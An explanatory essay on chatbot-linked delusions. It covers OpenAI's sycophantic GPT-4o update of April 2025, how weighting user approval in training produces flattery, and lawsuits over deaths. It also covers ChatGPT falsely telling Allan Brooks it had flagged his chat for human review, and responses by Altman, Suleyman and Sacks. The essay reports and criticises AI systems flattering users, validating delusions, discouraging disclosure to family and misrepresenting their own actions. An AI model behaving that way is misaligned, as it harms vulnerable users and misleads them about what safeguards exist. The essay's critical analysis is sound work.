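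If the chatbots mostly fail to recognise the situation, better examples should help, and more capable models should recognise it more easily. If their drives are wrong, training will hide the symptom without fixing the problem. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 92% of a set of difficult mental health conversations, up from 27% for the version released in August. OpenAI designed and scored this test itself, but clinicians who compared the new model's replies with GPT-4o's also found 39% fewer undesirable ones.

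Chatbots from different companies also differ. In *AI-induced psychosis*, Hua (2025) had one model play nine users with increasingly severe symptoms, including one who ends up selling his house to promote a theory about prime numbers. The Chinese model Kimi K2 told a user that he needed "not validation, but immediate clinical help". So a chatbot trained on human text evidently doesn't have to go along with everything.

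Yudkowsky and Soares had expected companies to make such progress eventually, because the problem was embarrassing and easy to see, and they predicted that other strange behaviour would follow. This makes their argument hard to test, because they could count it as support if chatbots keep encouraging delusions, and say that companies have only covered up a symptom if they stop. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) criticises the pair's whole book as unfalsifiable.

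The complaint is a little too strong here, since the prediction of new strange behaviour could turn out to be wrong. But Yudkowsky and Soares didn't say how much strange behaviour to expect, or by when. Any large AI system will eventually do something odd, so they would need to say in advance which kinds of failure come from wrong drives and which are ordinary mistakes.

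## The engineers who blamed OpenAI

Yudkowsky and Soares treated chatbot-linked delusions as a sign that nobody knows how to give an AI the drives its makers intend. Two software engineers who reacted to Lewis's posts made the more ordinary complaint that OpenAI was selling a harmful product and ought to fix it.

Jackson Doherty, an engineer at the software company TipLink, asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to "fix your model to stop driving people insane". Wilkins also quotes Wilson Hobbs, the Rivet engineer who had asked people to imagine thousands of less prominent users in Lewis's position. Hobbs wrote that "people have taken their own lives due to ChatGPT" and that nobody seemed to want to take that to its logical conclusion, "especially not OpenAI". He added that many people now need falsehoods to be true "so they can raise more money".

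Hobbs finished with "Do not anthropomorphize the lawnmower", an old programmers' joke about Larry Ellison, the founder of Oracle. A lawnmower that cuts off your hand is only mowing and doesn't hate you. Hobbs was probably accusing OpenAI of following its incentives rather than of malice. Wilkins thought the incentive was engagement (how often and how long people use a product), which companies can show to investors, but the words he quotes from Hobbs mention only money.

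Doherty's demand makes sense only if OpenAI could change how ChatGPT treated such users. Three months earlier, it had shown that it could.

### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company turns a raw language model into ChatGPT. The model first learns from examples of ideal replies, written by people or by other models. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

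OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts, and that choice can decide whether the model learns to flatter. Suppose there are only two signals, quality and user approval, and approval has a weight of w:

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

One ChatGPT user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea. In a made-up scoring example, an honest answer gets 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one gets 0.5 for quality and 0.9 for approval.

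| Weight on approval | Score of the honest answer | Score of the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 37% | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 44% | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The honest answer wins until the weight on approval reaches about 43%. If the weight starts at 30% and two teams each make a change that adds seven points, either change looks harmless when they test it alone, but together they raise the weight to 44% and the flattering answer wins. Training repeats this comparison over many prompts, so even a narrow win can become a general tendency to flatter.

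A rating also comes too early to catch some kinds of harm. Someone who has just been told that he has discovered a new branch of mathematics may well click thumbs-up, and he can't usefully retract the rating when he learns a month later that the discovery was nonsense. OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of what went wrong in April 2025, that it had focused too much on "short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

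### The update of April 2025

The update to GPT-4o reached all users on Friday 25 April. It combined several changes meant to improve the model's memory, update its information and make better use of feedback. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI concluded that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

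OpenAI said the new version praised people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company also found that the memory feature sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. That finding makes Max Spero's guess about Lewis's saved memory slightly more plausible.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

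| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Set tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings and usage among a small number of real users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing | Experienced staff's impressions | Some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off |

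In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. The test was a weak check here because it partly measured user approval, which the new reward signal had trained the model to win.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in an A/B test preferred a version of ChatGPT that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going. According to three employees, that team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

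OpenAI describes this differently. It acknowledges earlier discussions about sycophancy in GPT-4o but says nobody explicitly flagged it during hands-on testing. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion took place outside the formal tests, but then OpenAI's account makes the warning sound vaguer than it was.

OpenAI released HH because users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Complaints began immediately. On Sunday night, staff changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even when other metrics looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

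The rollback only partly fixed the sycophancy. OpenAI restored a version from late March, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. That version was better at maths, science and coding than the one before it, and the company did not want to lose those gains.

Doherty was therefore right that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less flattering, and in April the company had acted within days. His phrase "driving people insane" goes further than OpenAI's accounts, which show that the model flattered people but not how this affected their mental health.

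### Deaths and lawsuits

When Hobbs wrote that people had taken their own lives "due to ChatGPT", the best-known death was that of Alex Taylor. Police shot Taylor, who was 35, during a crisis on 25 April 2025. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) summarises Rolling Stone's reporting on him. Taylor had bipolar disorder and schizoaffective disorder, an illness that combines psychosis with episodes of depression or mania. He came to believe he had met a conscious being inside ChatGPT and that OpenAI had killed her. On his last day, ChatGPT's first replies appeared to encourage his anger, and later ones urged him to get help. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, who summarised several such cases for psychiatrists, describe his death as a suicide.

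Taylor died on the day OpenAI finished releasing the sycophantic update. But he seems to have formed his beliefs earlier that month, so the update can't easily explain how they began.

Wilkins also wrote in July that breakdowns after chatbot use had led to "violent death and suicide", but named no cases in that article. Hobbs therefore had some basis for saying that people had died. He had much less basis for saying "due to", because press reports can show that someone used ChatGPT heavily before dying, but not whether they would have died anyway.

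Far more evidence became public in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended. PolitiFact quotes a reply from the court records in which ChatGPT told Adam that his brother had met only the version of him he chose to show. In contrast, it said of itself, "I'm still here. Still listening. Still your friend."

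After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This is an important admission about the product, but it doesn't establish that the product caused Adam's death.

OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. By then, The New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By July 2026, there were more than two dozen suits over deaths and psychological, financial and other harm, according to *Lawsuit Alleges That ChatGPT Encouraged Suicide of Woman Who Walked Into Traffic* (Dupré, 2026). One of the newest came from the family of Christian Faith Madison, who died in June 2025 at 29. She had first used ChatGPT for emails and expenses. Her family alleges that it later fed her religious delusions and encouraged her suicide, and that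 GPT-4o was a defective product.

These remain allegations. In September 2026, Cole's *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (2026) still used the word "allegedly" when describing the emotional reliance on ChatGPT that preceded the death of Austin Gordon, aged 40. None of the suits has led to a known finding that ChatGPT caused a death. In June, Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states had also subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users. The subpoenas demand information and don't mean that the states have found any wrongdoing.

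A verdict for one of the families would not fully vindicate Hobbs either. In a California product-liability case, the family generally has to show that a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only one, so a court could hold OpenAI liable for the death of someone who was already very ill. Psychiatric researchers quoted by Columbia Magazine have no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and suspect that the reported cases involve people who were already close to serious illness. They were talking about psychosis, though, and a person can be suicidal without it.

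Coincidence also makes it hard to tell whether ChatGPT contributed to a death. Stanford University researchers found that 24% of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults had used language models for mental health. OpenAI's own estimates imply that more than a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent. Among so many people in distress, some would die after talking to ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone. The chat logs in the lawsuits are therefore more informative than the number of deaths, because they can show whether the chatbot pushed a particular person towards help or away from it.

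Sometimes a chatbot's replies may not be the main problem. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) is about Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health analyst who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but not her therapist, parents or best friend. Making the chatbot less flattering would not have alerted any of them.

Hobbs's phrase "due to ChatGPT" is defensible if he meant that the chatbot probably contributed to some deaths, but it goes beyond the evidence if he meant that those people would otherwise have lived.

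### Engagement and investors

OpenAI's motives are hard to establish, but its staff have described what it measured. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues objected, because until then OpenAI had judged itself by its research. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure, and HH did well on it.

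OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company looks at whether people return, since this shows that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". That is often true, but the return rate also rises when someone comes back every day because he believes the chatbot is alive.

OpenAI had its own evidence that heavy use can be a bad sign. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), it analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or unhappy people may use the chatbot more, so this doesn't prove that it harmed them, but a company can't assume that its heaviest users are doing well.

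The strongest support for Hobbs came three months after his post. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees who could see OpenAI's Slack messages described this to The New York Times.

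The goal is based on how many people use ChatGPT on a given day, not how long each one stays, so OpenAI could reach it by attracting more people who want help with spreadsheets. That makes it less damning than it may sound, but the message still shows managers treating the safer model's lack of appeal as an urgent business problem.

But Hobbs was too sweeping when he wrote that no one seemed to want to face the consequences. In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how the technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. Other employees thought adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Krueger later said that some of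 the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Investors have also heard about the risk. In September 2025, Barclays analysts sent clients a note about Tim Hua's test of chatbots with simulated users. They wrote that "there is still more work that needs to be done" to make models safe, according to Tangermann's *Financial Experts Concerned That Driving Users Into Psychosis Will Be Bad*. The quoted part of the note is mild and doesn't estimate what the problem might cost. Still, a company that needs investors' money has some reason to avoid worrying them about this.

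A psychiatrist made a similar argument in *OpenAI Finally Admits ChatGPT Causes Psychiatric Harm* (Psychiatric Times, 2025). He had "absolutely no trust" in Altman or OpenAI as benefactors, but trusted them to protect their investment. He thought bad press had frightened the company and that it might now "do the right thing for the wrong reasons". The headline overstates what OpenAI admitted, which was that ChatGPT had been too agreeable and had failed to recognise signs of delusion or dependency.

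His argument addresses only part of Hobbs's complaint. He expected AI companies to regulate themselves only if the press and the courts forced them to, so he agreed that commercial interests alone would not be enough. Legal pressure is also slow. A company can see a rise in daily users the next morning, but a lawsuit may be filed a year after a death and take several more years to resolve. But the states' subpoena arrived while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company in that position has to take it seriously. Hobbs was right about the pressure to grow, but the need to raise money can also push a company towards safety once the harm is public.

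### Allan Brooks's million words

Some of OpenAI's failures seem to have had little to do with money. The best account of them comes from Steven Adler, who worked at OpenAI for four years, partly on safety research, and announced his departure in January 2025. He read the complete conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, the man who gave up his supposed mathematical discovery after consulting Gemini.

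Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto, had no psychiatric history. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and it reassured him more than fifty times, according to Jutla and colleagues. The conversation ran to over a million words and 300 hours. If most of that fell within the three weeks in which he was spiralling, as Nolan's account suggests, he was spending about 14 hours a day on it, which would have left little time for sleep or other people.

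*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) begins with Brooks telling ChatGPT, after he realised it had misled him, that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and later said that the chat was "marked for human review". Neither claim was true, as ChatGPT can't request a human review or see whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. The claims were so convincing that Adler asked OpenAI whether it had added such a function since he left, and the company confirmed that it had not.

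John David Pressman described the same confusion, in which people can't tell a chatbot's real features from invented ones. It was more dangerous here because someone who believes he has already reported a problem may not report it again. Taylor, too, had believed ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks tried again by writing to OpenAI's support staff. He described severe psychological effects and offered them the transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him and managing what it remembered. He wrote back, "This is a serious report of psychological harm," and asked for someone on the safety or legal team. In the next reply, support explained that chatbots make mistakes and suggested using the thumbs-down button. A third attempt went no better. Adler has some sympathy for support staff, who deal with huge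 numbers of questions and have no training in handling a crisis.

OpenAI already had classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that could recognise when ChatGPT was validating a user too much. In his most important finding, Adler reports that these tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. But he told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", so nothing happened in response.

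Adler had left OpenAI before Brooks's crisis in May 2025, so he was inferring how the company used its classifiers from the transcript and from its lack of response. OpenAI may have been running them only for research, or not at all on ordinary chats. Either way, it could have noticed what was happening to Brooks by running a program it had already written. It would then have had to decide what to do with the result.

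A classifier that detects excessive agreement will also flag harmless praise for a birthday poem, so OpenAI would still have had to choose a threshold and a response. Futurism describes using these existing tools as one of Adler's biggest and simplest suggestions. He also proposed giving ChatGPT an up-to-date list of its features and nudging people in very long chats to start new ones. The nudges fit researchers' finding that chatbots' own earlier replies can pull them further off course.

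Adler doesn't think the problems are "intrinsic to AI", which supports Doherty's demand that OpenAI fix them. When asked about Adler's findings, OpenAI said that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

### What OpenAI did

OpenAI didn't comment on Lewis. When Wilkins asked about him in July 2025, the company referred him to a statement it had already given Futurism for other articles, in which it said that people were "forming connections or bonds with ChatGPT" and that it had to "approach these interactions with care". It was reasonable for OpenAI not to discuss one user's mental health, but readers could learn very little about delusions from the statement it reused.

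OpenAI had also told Futurism that it now employed a full-time psychiatrist to help research ChatGPT's effects on its users. The psychiatrist had experience in forensic psychiatry, which deals with legal questions. OpenAI said it was developing ways to measure how the chatbot affects people emotionally, so this work had begun before Doherty and Hobbs complained.

A larger change came in August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model. It flattered users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. Hua tested it and found it a "notable improvement" on GPT-4o, because it disagreed with the simulated users while still sounding supportive. Stanford psychiatrists working with Common Sense Media, a child safety group, compared the two models and also thought GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems. It gave advice suited to the person's condition rather than just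 a crisis line. But it had trouble spotting harmful patterns that developed over many messages, as Brooks's had. The MIT group found improvement too, except when simulated users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

These outside tests matter because OpenAI measures its own progress and has an interest in the result. Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are "more inclined to publish materials that reflect positively" on them. The outside results show a change in the same direction as OpenAI's, though they can't confirm its size. They also measure the chatbot's replies, and nobody has shown how many fewer people became ill.

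Many users were unhappy to lose GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. The reaction was strong enough that Turley's interview with The Verge a week after the launch, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next*, began with it. OpenAI soon let paying customers use GPT-4o again, and didn't permanently remove it from ChatGPT until February 2026. The protests show why Doherty's request was harder to carry out than it sounds. Many customers liked the warmth that worried clinicians, and people who felt attached to the old model had every reason to say so, while those it had harmed might not have been able to complain.

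OpenAI also began looking for different kinds of danger in people's chats. Before 2025 its investigators had searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI says automated systems now flag worrying conversations, which trained staff then assess in context. If someone seems to be planning to hurt other people, a small team can ban the account and may call the police when the threat is imminent. When OpenAI described this team, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because it considered ChatGPT conversations uniquely private.

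That policy protects people who might stop confiding in anyone if they expected the police to come. It also means that the chatbot's reply may be the only response an adult planning suicide receives.

Human reviewers can reach only a small fraction of the people who might need them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each of the roughly 560,000 people a week in OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania, the work would take about 93,000 hours a week, or more than 2,300 full-time reviewers. For most users, safety therefore depends on how the model responds.

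Teenagers have an extra safeguard that OpenAI (2025) described in October of that year. Their parents may receive an alert if software and trained reviewers see possible signs of serious self-harm. A year later, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that the alerts had not worked as intended. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Common Sense Media reached this conclusion the same week, after finding that the product failed in five key areas. The group had helped to show a year earlier that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, so it can't easily be accused of refusing to give OpenAI credit.

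## What leaders in AI said afterwards

None of the people who reacted to Lewis's posts in July 2025 ran a leading AI company. In August, three people with far more influence over chatbots spoke about the same danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about it on 11 August. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed it in a podcast episode dated 15 August. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, published an essay on a related worry on 19 August.

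### Altman on fragile users

Altman wrote his post while OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many users were protesting. The Decoder quotes him saying that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. He wrote that if a user was "in a mentally fragile state and prone to delusion", OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce that. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* quotes his view that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play but "a small percentage cannot".

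Altman's statement was much more direct than the one about "connections or bonds" that OpenAI had reused when Futurism asked about Lewis. He also said the company had been closely watching the effects of attachment for about a year. If so, it is odd that none of OpenAI's release checks in April 2025 tested for sycophancy.

Altman kept describing the people at risk in the same way. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* quotes another post, in which he wrote of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Later, Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the rival chatbot Grok, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that almost a billion people used it and that some "may be in very fragile mental states".

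The word "fragile" implies that the cause lies mainly in the user. That fits many of the patients doctors have described, whose illness a chatbot seems to have worsened, but it fits less well with OpenAI's own account of April 2025, in which the company blamed how it had trained the model.

Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 40 to 120 million people. Altman could still be right that the percentage is very small, since most people who are prone to strange beliefs never have a crisis. But even 0.07%, OpenAI's own estimate, came to about 560,000 people a week.

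Landymore's *Sam Altman Lets Loose About AI Psychosis* reports that Altman replied to Musk by complaining that Musk sometimes called ChatGPT too restrictive and now called it too relaxed. Altman said OpenAI had to protect vulnerable users while letting everyone else benefit. Landymore grants that Musk was a poor critic, because Grok's selling point is that it has few restrictions, but thinks Altman came close to dismissing the deaths as a consequence of ChatGPT's popularity. Popularity does make some coincidental crises likely, but it also means that a small flaw in the model can hurt many people.

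### "Mitigated"

On 14 October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax ChatGPT's restrictions in most cases. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reports that he said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" as a precaution, which made it less useful and enjoyable for people without mental health problems. He said users would soon have more control over its tone, and verified adults would get access to erotica from around December.

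The announcement came surprisingly early. Keegan pointed out in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that just over a month earlier, Altman had presented a 120-day plan to protect users in crisis. Well over half of the 120 days remained.

Altman claimed only to have mitigated the problem, not solved it. OpenAI had evidence of progress, including its own test of the updated model on difficult mental health conversations. But it published that result and its weekly estimates 13 days after Altman's post, so nobody outside the company could check his claim when he made it. Better replies also don't show how many fewer people came to harm. And Altman was using a cautious chatbot's progress to justify a less cautious one, which would need its own tests.

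Altman's main safeguard was to let users choose. He wrote that ChatGPT would "act like a friend", but "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". Having that choice protects people who can treat the friendship as a kind of game. But Altman had written two months earlier that a small percentage of users can't keep role-play and reality apart, and those users may want such a friend the most.

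The remark about "usage-maxxing" is also hard to reconcile with events inside OpenAI that same month, when the head of ChatGPT declared the "Code Orange" because the safer chatbot lacked appeal. Competitors added to the pressure, as rivals such as xAI already offered more sexually explicit chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). Still, Altman's stated reason may have been true, since plenty of healthy adults did find ChatGPT too restrictive.

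The Information had predicted in September that such problems would persist. Its columnist argued that it could be hard to stop a chatbot playing along with delusions without also removing its warmth, curiosity and ability to role-play. Altman was trying to bring back that warmth, some of which Suleyman would have given up.

Altman had explained the principle behind his decision in a September interview. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that adults should have wide latitude to explore ideas. He could imagine ChatGPT telling terminally ill adults that assisted suicide was "in their option space" in countries where it is legal, but he thought the chatbot shouldn't argue for or against it. He was more willing to intervene with young people, and suggested that OpenAI might call the authorities if it couldn't reach their parents. He said this was not a "final position" and admitted that it would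 conflict with privacy.

Age is a poor guide to who is losing touch with reality, although it is a convenient cutoff because a company can try to verify it. Allan Brooks was 47 when ChatGPT convinced him that he had made a mathematical discovery.

### The *Vanity Fair* interview

A year later, Altman gave *Vanity Fair* a two-part interview. The magazine's editor, Mark Guiducci, asked whether he knew of the journalist Laura Reiley. Altman did not. Reiley's 29-year-old daughter, Sophie Rottenberg, had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hidden them from her therapist. Guiducci explained that Reiley had written an essay about her daughter's death. He was saying that ChatGPT had not told Rottenberg to kill herself when an OpenAI publicist interrupted. The publicist said two minutes were left and asked to "talk a little bit about the future", according to the exchange in TMZ's *Sam Altman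 Confronted About ChatGPT Helping 29-Year-Old Woman Edit Her Suicide Notes* (2026).

The interruption made the headline of IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On'* (2026), but Altman went on to answer. He called these "some of the hardest questions that we face". He acknowledged that some people turn to AI because they aren't comfortable talking to a human therapist, and said there were good and bad versions of this. He first said OpenAI should "probably not" give researchers people's private conversations from their worst moments "without their consent", then withdrew the "probably". He said OpenAI relied on expert opinion as much as it could, "but experts also aren't sure what to do".

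Reiley replied in *Vanity Fair* on 9 October 2026. She called it "the wrong answer", according to Giacomazzo's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*. She found the appeal to privacy "a little rich" from an industry that depends on personal information. She thought the remark about experts was "either disingenuous or misinformed", because researchers had been saying clearly that they needed users' conversations. She wants OpenAI to let researchers study the chats of users who have died.

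Altman was right that experts were unsure. In August 2025 Vaile Wright, who directs healthcare innovation at the American Psychological Association, told The Washington Post that "we just don't have the empirical evidence" to understand what was going on, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reprinted. But this uncertainty supports Reiley's case at least as much as Altman's, because one reason researchers know so little is that AI companies hold most of the evidence. Even the most detailed study of delusional conversations had logs from only 19 people.

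Reiley underrates consent as a reason for caution. A user's chats may contain secrets about relatives and friends, and a family may disagree about sharing them. But someone who has died can't give permission, so Altman's rule would in practice keep researchers from reading most of the conversations with the worst outcomes. OpenAI could ask users whether researchers may read their chats after they die, much as countries ask people about organ donation.

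Rottenberg died on 4 February 2025, more than two months before OpenAI released its most sycophantic update, so her case did not result from that mistake. According to Reiley, ChatGPT discussed increasingly serious suicidal thoughts with her and helped edit her suicide note. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri expressed sympathy for the family and said the company was still strengthening its safeguards with help from clinicians.

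Reiley also uploaded the manuscript of her book about Sophie to ChatGPT and asked it to judge its own conduct. It replied that it had done wrong and owed an apology, but said this did not prove it had caused Sophie's death. Reiley was struck by its remark that good therapeutic language is not the same as "reliable clinical judgment in a live, unfolding crisis". The remark is sensible, but the exchange is weak evidence about what went wrong, because a chatbot that tends to agree with its user would probably agree with a grieving mother's manuscript.

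### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

Suleyman, who co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, was concerned about chatbots that people take for conscious beings. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, Suleyman (2025) uses the term "Seemingly Conscious AI" for a system that imitates consciousness convincingly, whether or not it has any. He describes his ideas as "hard, highly speculative".

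The Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI boss warns the illusion of conscious AI could trigger psychosis* reports that he thought AI that seems conscious could arrive within two to three years, using technology that already existed or soon would. He called its arrival "inevitable and unwelcome". But in a passage that PC Gamer quotes, he also argued that it won't emerge by accident and "will arise only because some may engineer it". These claims are consistent only if he expected at least one company to build it regardless of his advice.

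His largest fear was that people would believe in the illusion so strongly that they would campaign for AI systems to have rights and even citizenship, which he expected to happen. He also worried about individuals, and warned that someone his readers knew "could start going down the rabbit hole" of believing that their AI was a conscious digital person. He thought this was unhealthy for such people, for society and for the people building the systems.

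He proposed that developers build AI that always presents itself as AI. In a passage reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), he wrote that it should not claim to have feelings such as shame or jealousy, and must not "trigger human empathy circuits" by claiming to suffer. His proposal is more specific than anything Altman offered, and a company can test whether a model follows it by counting how often the model makes such claims.

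Later research gives Suleyman's proposal some support. In the logs of 19 people harmed by chatbots, the chatbots often presented themselves as sentient, especially in long conversations. But only about half of those users were preoccupied with whether the AI was sentient. Most of the others had developed scientific theories, as Brooks had with mathematics. Lewis's screenshots concern a secret file. A chatbot that followed Suleyman's rule could still tell someone that he had uncovered a conspiracy.

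Suleyman also treats two different kinds of belief as one. A delusion persists despite clear evidence against it. The evidence on whether an AI could be conscious is unclear, so taking the possibility seriously isn't delusional. Alex Taylor's conviction that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT was far more specific, and it frightened and enraged him. Clinicians have reason to worry about beliefs like Taylor's, but a campaign for AI rights should be debated on its merits rather than treated as a mental health problem.

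### Sacks and the moral panic

David Sacks spoke on All-In, a podcast he hosts with Jason Calacanis and other investors. Calacanis had said a month earlier that someone needed to get Lewis help. The hosts discussed chatbots' tendency to agree with users and whether people's behaviour came from conditions they already had, according to Shortform's *AI Psychosis, America's Broken Social Fabric, Trump Takes Over DC Police* (2025).

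Sacks rejected "the whole concept" of AI psychosis. "What are we talking about here? People doing too much research?" he asked, in remarks that Gizmodo published. He compared concern about it to "the moral panic that was created over social media". Sacks accepted that the United States had a mental health crisis but didn't believe that AI was responsible.

His doubts were more reasonable in August 2025 than they may sound now. The evidence was mostly press reports, some of which were bound to describe coincidences, and Wright said the following week that there were "just a lot of anecdotal stories". Gizmodo disagreed with him but wrote that there was probably some truth in what he said.

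His joke about research is harder to defend. From the outside, Brooks seemed to be doing too much research, but his case was alarming because ChatGPT kept reassuring him whenever he had doubts. The comparison with social media doesn't settle much either, because people can exaggerate the danger of one technology and be right about the next.

Clinicians have since found patients whose records tie worsening delusions to chatbot use. Dolan sums up the Vanderbilt findings as "rare but real", which is consistent with Sacks's view that the press exaggerated but not with his claim that the concept is empty. Scott Alexander's strictest estimate, from the survey of his blog's readers, was one new case a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, 340 million Americans would have about 3,400 new cases a year. Most people would never meet someone affected, but the cases would still be a serious problem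 for hospitals and for the companies whose products were involved.

Sacks's opinion mattered because he advised the White House. If the danger is imaginary, there is little reason to regulate chatbots because of it. By October, Senator Josh Hawley was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Another host, Chamath Palihapitiya, blamed loneliness. That may be part of the explanation, since lonely people could be more likely both to become ill and to spend hours with a chatbot. Gizmodo objected that Palihapitiya had encouraged Uber founder Travis Kalanick's idea that chatbots could make new scientific discoveries. But optimism about chatbots' abilities is not a symptom, and people were already beginning to use the phrase "AI psychosis" more broadly.

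### Executives with "AI psychosis"

By the following spring, the term "AI psychosis" had a second meaning. On 24 May 2026, Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the cloud storage company Box, wrote on X that "CEOs are uniquely prone to AI psychosis". He meant that they overrate AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. The Miami Herald's *Box CEO Aaron Levie diagnoses ‘AI psychosis' in his fellow tech executives* describes Levie as "an AI bull".

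Levie's explanation was that chief executives are too far from "the last mile of work", the checking and fixing that turn an AI's output into something a business can rely on. An executive might ask for a draft contract, get a good one in a minute and conclude that an agent could do the lawyer's job. TechSpot quotes him as saying such executives see only "the happy path" and often don't consider "the next 10 or 20 things that have to happen".

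A little arithmetic shows why those later steps matter. Suppose that a job has n steps, that each succeeds with probability p, and that one failure spoils the result:

chance that the whole job succeeds = pⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agent gets each step of a job right 95% of the time. A one-step demonstration will nearly always impress, but a 10-step job will succeed only about 60% of the time, and a 20-step job about 36%. If the agent improves to 99% per step, the 20-step job will succeed about 82% of the time. As agents improve, an executive's confidence in them can go from badly wrong one year to nearly right the next.

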